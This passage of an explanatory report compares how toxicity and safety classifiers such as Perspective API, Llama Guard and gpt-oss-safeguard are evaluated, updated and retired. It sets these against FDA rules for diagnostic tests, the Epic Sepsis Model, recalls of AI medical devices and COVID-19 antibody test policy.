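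Those rates are for the researchers' own classifiers. For Perspective, they published a few examples and a set of correlations. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which speakers of African American English understand as harmless, a score of 95%. The correlation between the dialect and Perspective's toxicity score was 0.31 and 0.45 in the two labelled collections, but only about 0.05 in random samples of tweets from two other collections. It was positive in all four, but the small correlations suggest that the problem was concentrated in the kinds of tweets that the labelled collections contained. The first labelled collection came from a search for words in a database of hate speech.

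Part of the bias came from the raters. In an experiment, Sap and colleagues asked workers whether African American English tweets could offend anyone, and 42.5% of answers were "yes". The figure fell to 33% when the instructions mentioned the tweet's dialect, and to 30% when they mentioned the author's likely race. A company could reduce this error by changing its instructions to raters, but outsiders can't tell how much that would have helped Perspective because, as Hartmann and colleagues note, Jigsaw never documented who its raters were.

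Errors also varied by language. A team including Luceri, Törnberg and Giordano (2023) found that Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. In another study that Hartmann and colleagues cite, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

Organizations that use a tool can partly make up for such errors by testing it on their own cases. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reports that the New York Times ran an experiment on Perspective's biases and told its moderators the results. A small forum that received Perspective through a plug-in would be less likely to have the staff for such testing.

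### Updates that changed published results

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, partly because slurs and coded language change. *A New Generation of Perspective API* describes one large change, the introduction of a single model for many languages. Jigsaw announced updates on a mailing list, but warned that it couldn't announce every one. Users couldn't request an older version.

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues measured the effect by rescoring old texts with Perspective. They began with RealToxicityPrompts, about 100,000 sentences that its makers had scored by September 2020 and split into prompts and continuations. Researchers give the prompts to a language model to see whether it continues them with toxic text. By February 2023, the number of prompts that counted as toxic had fallen from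 21,744 to 11,676, or by 46%. (The paper's text gives 49%.) The drop was larger at the top of the scale, where only 5,228 of the 25,000 full sentences that had originally scored 0.75 or more still did. A forum that held sentences scoring 0.75 or more for review would have had about a fifth as many to check, without changing any settings.

They then rescored the outputs of 37 language models on HELM, a public benchmark that was less than six months old. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, but 24 changed rank, so at least 11 moved only because other models' shares changed. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd when its share of toxic outputs fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. The models' shares were so close that a small change in the scorer could reorder them.

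Research on making models less toxic had a similar problem. Researchers often compared a new method's Perspective scores with scores copied from earlier papers. One method, UDDIA, had an average worst-case toxicity of 33.2% when it was published, and 23.6% when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs a few months later. A rival method that was no better could have appeared to be an improvement of almost ten points just because it was scored later. The rescoring doesn't show which version of Perspective was closer to human judgement. The newer one may well have been better, but users who didn't know about the improvement could still have been misled by it.

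Perspective's errors could also go unnoticed if a developer used it both to filter a language model's training data and to measure the finished model's toxicity. Harmless African American English that Perspective rated as toxic would be removed from the training data and would count against the model in the evaluation. A model that had learned to avoid the dialect would get a better score. Hartmann and colleagues therefore want any successor to be independent of the systems it evaluates.

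### Closing with a year's notice

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure of Perspective API to evolving AI capabilities, which have reduced demand for a standalone tool, and to the company's turn to "new challenges". It doesn't cite accuracy or bias. Users had nearly a year to prepare, since *Add Perspective API* (qixils, 2026) quoted Jigsaw's email about the closure on 8 January. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or higher usage limits after February but let existing users continue until the end of December.

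OpenAI gave no such notice when it removed its text classifier in 2023. A year gives a website time to run Perspective and a replacement on the same comments, see where they disagree and choose a new threshold. It can't make that comparison after Perspective closes. A site also has to decide what its software does when it receives no score. A site that publishes every comment Perspective hasn't flagged may publish everything on 1 January, while one that waits for a low score may publish nothing.

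Jigsaw offers Perspective's users no direct migration support and mentions only that there are "various tools" that Perspective inspired. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for a plug-in that connects Perspective to the forum software Discourse, someone who had seen the closure notice asked whether general language models could replace Perspective. Discourse already offered a feature that uses a language model to sort posts, but another user had complained that the model they tried, Gemini Flash 2.0, was no longer good enough for their community.

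Researchers have a different problem, because a new tool can't reproduce old scores. Hartmann and colleagues advise them to save Perspective's scores before the closure, with the date of each query and the threshold used, and have published scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. This archive lets others check some past results, but it has no scores for texts that nobody submitted before the closure.

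They also ask Jigsaw to release its model versions and its instructions to raters, or to hand the project to a group that could maintain it. Dynabench, a benchmarking platform that began at Meta, made a similar move to the nonprofit MLCommons in 2022. Some of the data might be hard to release because Perspective's contributors included publishers who did not want their comments made public. Releasing the rating instructions would raise fewer privacy problems and would help explain errors that outsiders have so far only been able to measure.

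### Microsoft's retirement of emotion recognition

Microsoft also gave about a year's notice when it retired the part of its widely used Face API that tried to infer a person's emotional state, but its reasons were much closer to OpenAI's. The API analysed pictures of faces for other companies' software. Microsoft explained in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that experts had no agreed definition of "emotions" and that the link between expression and feeling didn't generalise across uses, regions and demographic groups. It also feared that customers could use the results to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services.

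This objection is more basic than a high error rate. To measure how often a classifier recognises anger, a tester needs to know which people in the pictures were angry. If a scowl can mean anger in one person and concentration in another, the tester can't learn who was angry by labelling scowls more accurately.

Microsoft closed emotion recognition to new customers on 21 June 2022 but let existing customers use it until 30 June 2023. The delay protected companies that had built products on it, but it exposed the people in their pictures to another year of inferences that Microsoft itself doubted. Perspective's year of notice didn't create this problem, at least by Jigsaw's account, because Jigsaw wasn't closing it over accuracy. Microsoft could have set an earlier deadline for emotion recognition than for the other features it retired at the same time. Those included detecting smiles, hair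 and makeup, which are visible in a photograph whatever the person feels.

Microsoft kept the retired capabilities for "controlled accessibility scenarios" such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people. The doubts about validity still apply there, but a blind person who wants a description of someone's face is in a different position from an employer who screens applicants. Narrowing the use let Microsoft keep a benefit while cutting off the uses it feared most, which was possible only because the software ran on its own servers.

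### Classifiers that anyone can download

Some AI companies release the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of their safety classifiers, so anyone who downloads them can run the classifiers on their own computers. Examples include Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, which screen what people ask a chatbot and what it answers. On 29 October 2025, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard, which comes in two sizes under a permissive licence (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report*, 2025).

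A downloadable model usually comes with a model card, which describes how it was built and what it is for. The card for Detoxify's *unbiased-toxic-roberta* recommends using the classifier for research and to help moderators find harmful content faster. It also warns that the classifier can flag humorous or self-deprecating swearing as toxic, so it may be biased against vulnerable minorities.

Makers disclose much less about training data. *TRACE* (2026), which compares published details of safety classifiers, lists 13,997 training examples for the first Llama Guard, partly from a public dataset. It gives no count for any later version, and for Llama Guard 4 it lists only "in-house data". WildGuard's 86,759 examples come from a named dataset. An outsider who tests a classifier trained on in-house data can't rule out that the training data included the test items.

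Unlike the others, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard has the user write a policy describing what to flag, then reasons about each item under that policy. It has no default policy, so *AprielGuard* (2025) had to supply one to compare it with other classifiers. The model's error rate depends partly on the policy, and a website with different rules would have to measure it again.

OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives the larger model an F1 score of 82.9% on one public test set and 79.3% on another. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the positive predictive value, so it doesn't show how a classifier trades one for the other. A classifier could score 80% by catching 80% of harmful items with 80% of its flags correct, or by never flagging a harmless item but missing a third of the harmful ones. The report also warns that a classifier trained on tens of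 thousands of good labelled examples may still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard.

### What outside tests found

Hu tested several downloadable classifiers and general-purpose language models on the same items. The table's last column applies Bayes' rule to the measured rates for a platform where 5% of items are harmful.

| Classifier | Harmless items wrongly flagged | Harmful items missed | Correct flags at a 5% base rate |
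|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 42% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 41% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 26% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 19% |
| General-purpose models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% | 12% |

Llama Guard and ShieldGemma flag little harmless text, but they miss a third to a half of what they are meant to catch. The last row matters for Perspective's users because many of them may switch to a general-purpose model. On average, those models wrongly flagged about seven times as many harmless items as Llama Guard 3. But the average covers models of very different quality, and gpt-5.4-mini's false-positive rate on Hu's full set of items was under 10%.

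A platform that sends only uncertain cases to a person also needs the classifier's confidence to be well calibrated. About 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence should be right, for example. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Hu measured a gap of 15.5 percentage points for Llama Guard 3 and 17.8 for ShieldGemma 9B. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which promotes a rival classifier, reports gaps of 9.5 and 11.9 points on a different set of benchmarks. ShieldGemma's error is about two points larger than Llama Guard 3's in both tests, but Hu's figures are about six points higher for each classifier. A platform therefore couldn't infer much about a classifier's calibration on its own content from a single figure in a model card.

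A newer version can be worse than the one it replaces. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Llama Guard 4 had a calibration error of 12.7 points, worse than Llama Guard 3's. It did far worse on log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, scoring 169 against Llama Guard 3's 47. A program that answered "50%" to every question would score about 69. Since Llama Guard 4's average calibration error was moderate, the likely cause is a limited number of mistakes made with near-total confidence. Human reviewers wouldn't see those mistakes if the platform sent them only uncertain cases.

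### Why a maker can't recall a download

If Meta found a serious fault in Llama Guard 3, it could correct the model card, publish a new version and delete the old one from its own page, but this wouldn't change the copies other people had already downloaded. Meta may not know who has them, and some will be inside products whose customers have never heard of the model. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permanently allows people to copy, modify and redistribute it, so OpenAI couldn't cancel that permission even if the classifier turned out to be inaccurate.

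Old versions of classifiers stay in use even when nothing is wrong with them. *TRACE* lists all four generations of Llama Guard as still available for download. OpenAI's 2019 detector of GPT-2 text stayed available after the company withdrew a better classifier from its website. Workado sold a student project from Hugging Face as a general AI detector, and a warning on the project's page wouldn't have reached Workado's customers.

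A hosted tool can keep influencing other systems after it is withdrawn. Perspective's scores shaped training data for other models, and that data won't change when Jigsaw switches the service off. Detoxify, the closest open substitute, learned from datasets that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it inherits Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Detoxify covers 7 languages, compared with Perspective's 18. An Arabic or Hindi forum could lose Perspective and find that Detoxify doesn't cover its language.

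### Choosing between a hosted tool and a download

With a hosted tool, the maker can fix an error for everyone, refuse dangerous uses and end the service on a set date. Users have to accept those decisions, including the ones they don't hear about. A downloaded classifier gives the same score to the same text for as long as the user keeps the same version and settings, which makes research repeatable. But it doesn't learn new slurs, and its known faults remain until the user replaces it.

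Hartmann and colleagues recommend that new research use downloadable models with clear version numbers, and human labels where possible. This advice suits researchers, who need to reproduce results, better than it suits busy forums, which need to catch current abuse. Results can still change with a downloaded model. If the classifier takes a written policy, editing one sentence of that policy can shift the results as much as a model update would, so users need to save the policy with the scores.

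The maker of a hosted tool could remove much of the conflict by keeping old versions available for a stated period and announcing each change. Hartmann and colleagues criticize OpenAI's Moderation API on this point because developers call it by a name ending in "latest", and the model behind that name can change.

Users can check both hosted and downloaded classifiers for problems, but the checks differ. For hosted tools, Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model, because any change in the scores shows that the tool has been updated. A downloaded classifier will keep giving those texts the same scores, so users have to collect new comments and have people label them to find out whether it still works.

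## How medical tests are approved, labelled and recalled

Jigsaw and Meta decided for themselves how to test their classifiers and what to publish about them. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees much of this for companies that sell diagnostic tests. US law treats these tests as medical devices, though many never touch a patient. FDA's *Overview of IVD Regulation* (an IVD, or in vitro diagnostic, is a test on a specimen taken from the body) explains that a test's safety depends mainly on how its false positives and false negatives affect patients' health.

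### Intended use and the routes to market

FDA judges a test against its intended use, a statement of what the test detects, in which patients, from what kind of specimen and for what purpose. *Labeling Requirements for In Vitro Diagnostic Products (IVD), Including LDTs* (2024), an FDA webinar for manufacturers, gives the example of FoundationFocus CDxBRCA. This test looks for alterations in the BRCA1 and BRCA2 genes in preserved ovarian tumour tissue, to help identify ovarian cancer patients eligible for a specific treatment. Offering it to patients with another cancer would be a new intended use, and the evidence from ovarian tumours might not cover it.

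The intended use also helps determine a test's risk class, which determines how much the maker has to prove before selling it. The FDA estimated the shares in the table.

| Risk class | Share of tests | Usual route to market | What the maker has to show first |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (low) | about 45% | Exempt from review | Usually nothing, but general rules on labelling and manufacturing apply |
| II (moderate) | about 50% | 510(k) clearance or de novo classification; some exempt | Similarity to a test already on the market or, for a new kind of test, that FDA's controls make it reasonably safe and effective |
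| III (high) | about 5% | Premarket approval | Reasonable assurance that the test itself is safe and effective |

Outside emergencies, there are three routes through FDA review. In a 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the law, the maker shows that the new test is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. FDA compares the two tests' accuracy and precision, often using stored patient samples, and rarely asks for a study that follows new patients. De novo classification is for a low- or moderate-risk test with nothing similar on the market. Once FDA has classified the test, later makers can use it as the comparison in a 510(k). Premarket approval is the most demanding route, in which FDA weighs the test's benefits against its risks.

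Regulators can clear a medical device because it resembles one already cleared, which spares the maker from repeating studies. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* describes chains of devices in which each was cleared for resembling the one before. If nobody tested whether the first device in a chain helped patients, nobody may have tested the later ones either.

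### The reference standard

To measure a test's error rates, the maker needs to know which people in the study have the condition. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) recommends studying people like those the test is intended for and comparing the new test with a reference standard, the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present. The reference standard can combine several methods, including later follow-up of the patient, but it can't use the new test's result, because the maker would then partly be comparing the test with itself.

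When the reference standard is too expensive or invasive to use on everyone, the maker can use it on only some participants. If the maker chose only those who tested positive, no one would find the cases that the test missed, and the detection rate would appear to be 100%. The guidance suggests also using the reference standard on a random sample of the other participants and correcting the estimates to account for those who weren't checked this way.

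If there is no reference standard, an expert panel may be able to define one, ideally before anyone collects a specimen. If it can't, the maker should report only how often the new test agrees with an existing one, and shouldn't call that agreement sensitivity or specificity. A new test that agreed with the old one 100% of the time would also miss every case the old one missed.

### What the label must contain

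The labelling rules, in section 809.10 of FDA's regulations, apply even to tests that are exempt from review. They list 15 items, of which these matter most to someone interpreting a result:

| Item | What the label must state |
|---|---|
| Intended use | What the test is for and whether it gives a number or a yes-or-no answer |
| Specimen | How to collect and store it, and which substances interfere with the test |
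| Procedure | Each step, with timings and quality checks |
| Limitations | What can affect the result, and when a result always calls for a further test |
| Expected values | The range of results in the populations studied, and how the maker established it |
| Performance | Measures such as accuracy, precision, sensitivity and specificity, with a summary of the data behind them |
| Date | When the maker last revised the label |

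A claim that a test is "98% accurate" leaves out almost all of this, including who took part in the study and what users must do to get the same accuracy. The instructions for PartoSure, a swab test in FDA's webinar, say to read the result at five minutes and not to interpret it after ten. Someone who reads it after half an hour can't rely on the published error rates. The label for another test in the webinar warns that it doesn't detect certain deletions in the ATM gene, so a negative result doesn't rule them out.

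A test's label must state which results, if any, always call for a more specific or more sensitive test. This rule is more useful than a general warning, like Turnitin's, against relying on one result.

FDA guidance makes it optional for a test's label to give the positive predictive value, although doctors need it to interpret a positive result. Many labels are also hard for outsiders to find. The FDA posts the labels of tests with premarket approval on its website, but not those of tests cleared because they are similar to an existing one, which are far more common.

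### Reports, recalls and revoked approvals

Once a test is on sale, a manufacturer that receives a complaint about a malfunction, serious injury or death has to notify FDA. Hospitals and laboratories must report a death they suspect is linked to the test to both FDA and the manufacturer, and a serious injury to the manufacturer. This system depends on someone noticing that the test was at fault. Staff can see when a pump stops working, but a patient wrongly told that she is healthy may not find out for years, and her doctor may never connect the later diagnosis with the earlier test.

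When a test is defective, the manufacturer usually recalls it voluntarily. The FDA can order a recall if the company refuses and the device is a risk to health, but it rarely has to. In a recall, the company may remove the product or correct it where it is, for example with a software update or a new label. The company must report to the FDA any correction or removal it makes to reduce a health risk.

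FDA then assigns the recall to one of three classes:

- Class I: there is a reasonable chance that using the product will cause serious harm or death.
- Class II: the product may cause temporary or reversible harm, or there is a remote chance of serious harm.
- Class III: the product is unlikely to cause harm but breaks the rules.

In a voluntary recall, the company notifies the distributors, hospitals and laboratories it supplied, and asks distributors to pass the notice on. Patients usually have to rely on their doctors to tell them. Separately, a laboratory that discovers errors in results it has already reported must promptly notify whoever ordered the tests and issue corrected reports. OpenAI took no such step when it withdrew its text classifier.

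European regulators publish manufacturers' warnings as "field safety notices", which cover anything from a labelling mistake to a faulty algorithm. In the US, FDA can also revoke a premarket approval, for instance if new evidence shows the test is unsafe or ineffective, or if its label is misleading. The company first gets notice and a chance to be heard, but FDA can suspend the approval immediately if continued sale would probably cause serious harm.

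### Tests made and used in one laboratory

Many tests never go through this system because the laboratory that designs them is the only one that uses them. According to MedTech Dive, FDA spent decades trying to extend its oversight to these laboratory-developed tests. The agency had claimed the power to regulate them but generally chose not to use it. A rule issued in May 2024 would have ended that policy in stages, and its labelling requirements would have applied to most of these tests from 6 May 2026.

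Laboratory groups sued, and on 31 March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the rule because FDA had exceeded its authority, according to AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025). AABB, an association for blood banks and related fields, had joined a coalition opposing the rule, arguing that it could burden laboratories financially, stifle innovation and compromise patient care. FDA didn't appeal, and in September 2025 it restored the old wording of its regulations. The May 2026 labelling deadline therefore passed without effect. Because the court objected to FDA's use of its authority and not to the details of the rule, a lasting change would probably have to come from Congress.

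These laboratories must still follow federal quality rules. A regulation reproduced by FindLaw requires them, before reporting a patient's result, to establish the accuracy, precision and other performance measures of any test they developed themselves. But these measures mostly concern whether the test detects a substance correctly. A laboratory could measure a protein in the blood precisely even if the protein had little to do with the disease. The FDA would also have reviewed that connection, which is called clinical validity.

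### The Epic Sepsis Model

Some software that warns clinicians about their patients also reaches hospitals without FDA review. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts certain software that supports clinicians' decisions, on conditions that include letting them independently review the basis for its recommendations. The best-studied example of unreviewed warning software is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Because the model is proprietary, it is doubtful that a nurse could fully review the basis for an alert, though Epic said its customers had "complete transparency".

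In 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 of the university's own patients. About 7% of the stays involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but caught only 33% of those with sepsis. Patients had sepsis in 12% of the stays with an alert, so staff would have to assess eight patients to find one case. The study's counts imply a false positive rate of about 17%, so an alert only about doubled the odds of sepsis.

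Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, compared with 0.63 in the Michigan study. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how each analysis defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh said Epic was in effect predicting which cases clinicians would recognise, and when. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh's objection was that Epic's definition was of little use to hospitals and patients, not that its analysis was wrong.

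The model's inputs may have had a similar problem. The first version used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and prescribed antibiotics could raise the patient's score. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that other researchers there suspected the scores reflected clinicians' own judgment in this way. Such a model could look accurate in a study but give doctors little new information.

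Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals need to do first. Jercich notes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the threshold was within Epic's recommended range. The reply also doesn't explain the missed cases, since a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases. The choice of threshold can't explain the low AUC either, because AUC is calculated across all thresholds.

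Epic's better argument was that the model would probably have identified 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. These patients, 7% of all those with sepsis, hadn't received antibiotics in time. The model flagged about 38 patients for each of these 183. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how quickly staff can check a patient and whether they still take the alerts seriously after many false ones. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, early in the pandemic, after nurses complained that there were too many.

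Epic also cited a study of about 11,500 patients that linked the model to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The study compared patients before and after the alerts were switched on, so other changes at the hospitals could have contributed. The model caught 86% of sepsis cases, compared with 33% in the Michigan study, and 34% of its positives were correct. The two studies differed in their hospitals, thresholds and reference standards, with the study Epic cited identifying sepsis from diagnosis codes. A label that gave either detection rate without stating how sepsis was defined would have misled hospitals.

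### The second version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. Hospitals can tune it on their own patients' records, and it was trained on a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on about 227,000 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported, and it outperformed the first version at every site.

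To compare the sites, they set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Threshold (0–100) | False positive rate | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 4% | 20% |

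MetroHealth had the lowest false positive rate, but a smaller share of its alerts was correct than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. The thresholds also varied so much that one hospital couldn't safely copy another's. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients before relying on it.

The study's 60% detection rate excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because the model can't give reliable scores in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model gave a usable early warning in only about 42% of all cases there (60% of the remaining 70%).

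The study's definition of sepsis also wasn't fully independent of the alerts being tested. It required orders for antibiotics and a culture, and the alerts were live, so an alert could prompt a doctor to place those orders. That would help the patient qualify as a sepsis case and make the alert look correct. Recorded sepsis rates didn't rise after the new version arrived, so this effect was probably small. The study wasn't designed to show whether the alerts saved lives.

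By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first. That was four years after the Michigan study and nearly three years after Epic released a better model.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

The FDA has cleared more than 1,300 AI-enabled devices, most of them for radiology, and nearly all through the 510(k) route. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 of these devices to the FDA's recall database. Sixty (6.3%) had been recalled, some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general. This suggests that testing before sale could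 have caught some of the faults.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and clearance period. But Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for whether the product included hardware, which can be recalled for faults unrelated to its AI.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, did take hardware into account. Of the 903 devices they studied, 43 had been recalled:

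| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Only 13 of the 43 recalled devices had a reported clinical study. Product type may explain part of the threefold difference in recall rates, because products that combined software with hardware were recalled almost six times as often as software alone. After adjustment for this and other features, a typical device's estimated chance of recall within a year was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty ranges, about 2% to 17% and 1% to 13%, overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance.

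Recalls are also an imperfect measure of whether a device works. A company that monitors its product closely may find more faults and issue more recalls than one that doesn't. A device can also perform exactly as labelled without helping patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared* reports that only three devices had been tested for their effect on patient outcomes.

The case for requiring clinical studies therefore rests less on the recall figures than on the Epic example, in which a test on real patients found problems that the maker's own figures had not shown. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring studies that follow patients forward in time, or granting clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. The second option would let a promising device reach patients early without leaving it on the market indefinitely on thin evidence. It wouldn't have affected Epic's first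 model, which had no clearance.

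## COVID-19 antibody tests sold before review

In March 2020, the FDA let companies sell COVID-19 antibody tests that it had not reviewed. It reversed the policy seven weeks later, after finding that many of the tests performed poorly or carried false claims. In February 2021, two senior FDA officials, Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, called the policy "flawed" in a New England Journal of Medicine article, *The FDA's Experience with Covid-19 Antibody Tests*.

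An antibody test detects antibodies that the immune system makes in response to the virus, which can show that someone has had COVID-19. It can't reliably diagnose a current infection, because in the first days the body may not have made enough antibodies to detect. Doctors diagnose current infections with virus tests, which detect the virus's genetic material or proteins.

### Emergency authorisation and the March policy

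In a declared emergency, the FDA can authorise a product it hasn't approved. An emergency use authorisation requires only reason to believe that the product "may be effective" and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, rather than the reasonable assurance needed for full approval. The US health secretary allowed these authorisations for COVID-19 tests on 4 February 2020.

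On 16 March the FDA waived even this lower standard for antibody tests. Under the FDA's *Policy for Diagnostic Tests for Coronavirus Disease-2019 during the Public Health Emergency* (2020), a company could sell a test once it had validated the test itself and notified the agency. Reports of results also had to include four statements:

- The FDA has not reviewed this test.
- A negative result doesn't rule out infection, and a virus test may be needed.
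- Antibody results should not be the "sole basis" for diagnosing or excluding infection.
- A positive result may come from infection with a different coronavirus.

The FDA reasoned that antibody tests were simpler than tests for the virus's genetic material and served only to identify antibodies. *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests* (Shah and Shuren, 2020) adds that early tests could help researchers find out how many people had been infected and whether antibodies protected them. The agency was also counting on expert users, since federal rules allowed only laboratories certified for complex testing, and clinics covered by their certificates, to run unauthorised tests. But the antibody section of the March policy mentioned only laboratories and "healthcare workers at the point-of-care", so a clinic could easily miss the restriction.

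In the same document, the FDA was stricter about virus tests. Their makers could also start selling before review, but the FDA expected them to apply for authorisation within 15 business days and to post performance data on their websites. It did not ask companies selling antibody tests to do either. It also did not specify how accurate an antibody test had to be, or how many samples a company had to try it on, for the test to count as validated.

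### What reached the market

Within two weeks, 37 manufacturers had told the FDA that they planned to sell antibody tests, and by the end of April 164 had, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA leaders recount flaws in 2020's open-door policy for COVID-19 antibody tests*. Some were reselling other companies' products, usually from outside the US. Some sellers falsely claimed that their tests were FDA-approved, could diagnose COVID-19, or could be used at home. On 17 April the agency wrote to healthcare providers about the false claims of approval.

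Governments added to the demand. *CDRH officials dissect early-pandemic test guidance missteps* (Oakes, 2021) recounts how the Trump administration promoted antibody tests as a way to reopen the economy and made insurers cover them at no cost to patients, even for uses that neither the science nor the FDA's stated limits supported. *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19* (West, Kobokovich and colleagues, 2021) describes proposals to use the results as "immunity passports" or to decide who could return to work.

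Even a perfect test could not have supported those uses, because nobody yet knew whether antibodies prevented reinfection, or for how long. None of the four required statements mentioned immunity. They warned against using the test to diagnose an infection, but many people wanted to use it to confirm that they were safe. Patients also saw the statements only after taking the test, because they appeared on the results report.

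### The independent evaluation

Meanwhile, the FDA and other health agencies helped the National Cancer Institute (NCI) set up its own evaluation of the tests. According to Shuren and Stenzel, the federal government had never before tested products itself to inform FDA authorisations. The standard panel had 30 blood samples with antibodies, taken from patients with confirmed infections, and 80 samples without antibodies, taken before 2020. Ten of the 80 came from people with HIV, to check whether HIV caused false positives.

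The FDA published results test by test, with the positive predictive value at a prevalence of 5%. (Prevalence is the medical term for the base rate.) These three tests all received or kept emergency authorisation:

| Test | Detection rate | False positive rate | Correct positives at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott Architect | 90.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Access Bio CareStart | 100% | 2.5% | 68% |
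| Biohit | 96.7% | 5.0% | 50% |

By early May, the FDA said that a "concerning number" of commercial antibody tests were performing poorly in the evaluation or were being marketed inappropriately.

The panel had enough samples to expose a bad test but too few to confirm an excellent one. Abbott's test gave no false positives on the 80 negative samples, but its true false positive rate could have been as high as 4.6%. Allowing for such uncertainty, the FDA estimated that if 5% of the people tested had antibodies, between 46% and 100% of positive results would be correct. The samples also weren't random, so antibody levels in ordinary patients could have been different.

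### The May reversal

On 4 May 2020 the FDA replaced its earlier policy with *Policy for Coronavirus Disease-2019 Tests During the Public Health Emergency (Revised)* (2020). Commercial manufacturers now had 10 business days to apply for emergency authorisation, counted from the day they notified the FDA or the day of the new policy, whichever was later. The FDA considered this long enough because manufacturers should already have validated any test they were selling. It would remove tests from its public list if their makers missed the deadline.

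The FDA also set a minimum accuracy for the first time. In a study with at least 30 positive and 75 negative samples, a test should have a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 95% (a false positive rate of at most 5%).

The FDA changed the required statements too. The old wording warned against using antibody results as the "sole basis" for diagnosing or excluding an infection, which left room to use them as partial evidence. OpenAI's and Turnitin's later warnings about their detectors had the same weakness. The new wording told users not to use antibody results to diagnose or exclude a current infection at all. The FDA also wanted the statements in the instructions for use, where laboratories would see them before running a test.

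The FDA only partly reversed its policy. Companies could still sell a test before review, but now only while they prepared an application. Laboratories that had developed their own tests still didn't have to apply, because the FDA wanted to concentrate on products that many laboratories might buy. By then it had authorised 12 antibody tests and had more than 200 under some form of review.

### What a positive result meant

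Quartz's *The FDA regrets flooding the market with Covid-19 antibody tests* notes that some immunologists thought the May criteria were still too lax. An example from guidelines by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), repeated by the test manufacturer QuidelOrtho, shows why. Suppose 1,000 people take a test that just meets the minimum, and 5% of them have antibodies. The test detects 45 of the 50 people with antibodies and wrongly flags about 47.5 of the 950 without, so the share of positives that are correct is

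45 / (45 + 47.5) ≈ 49%

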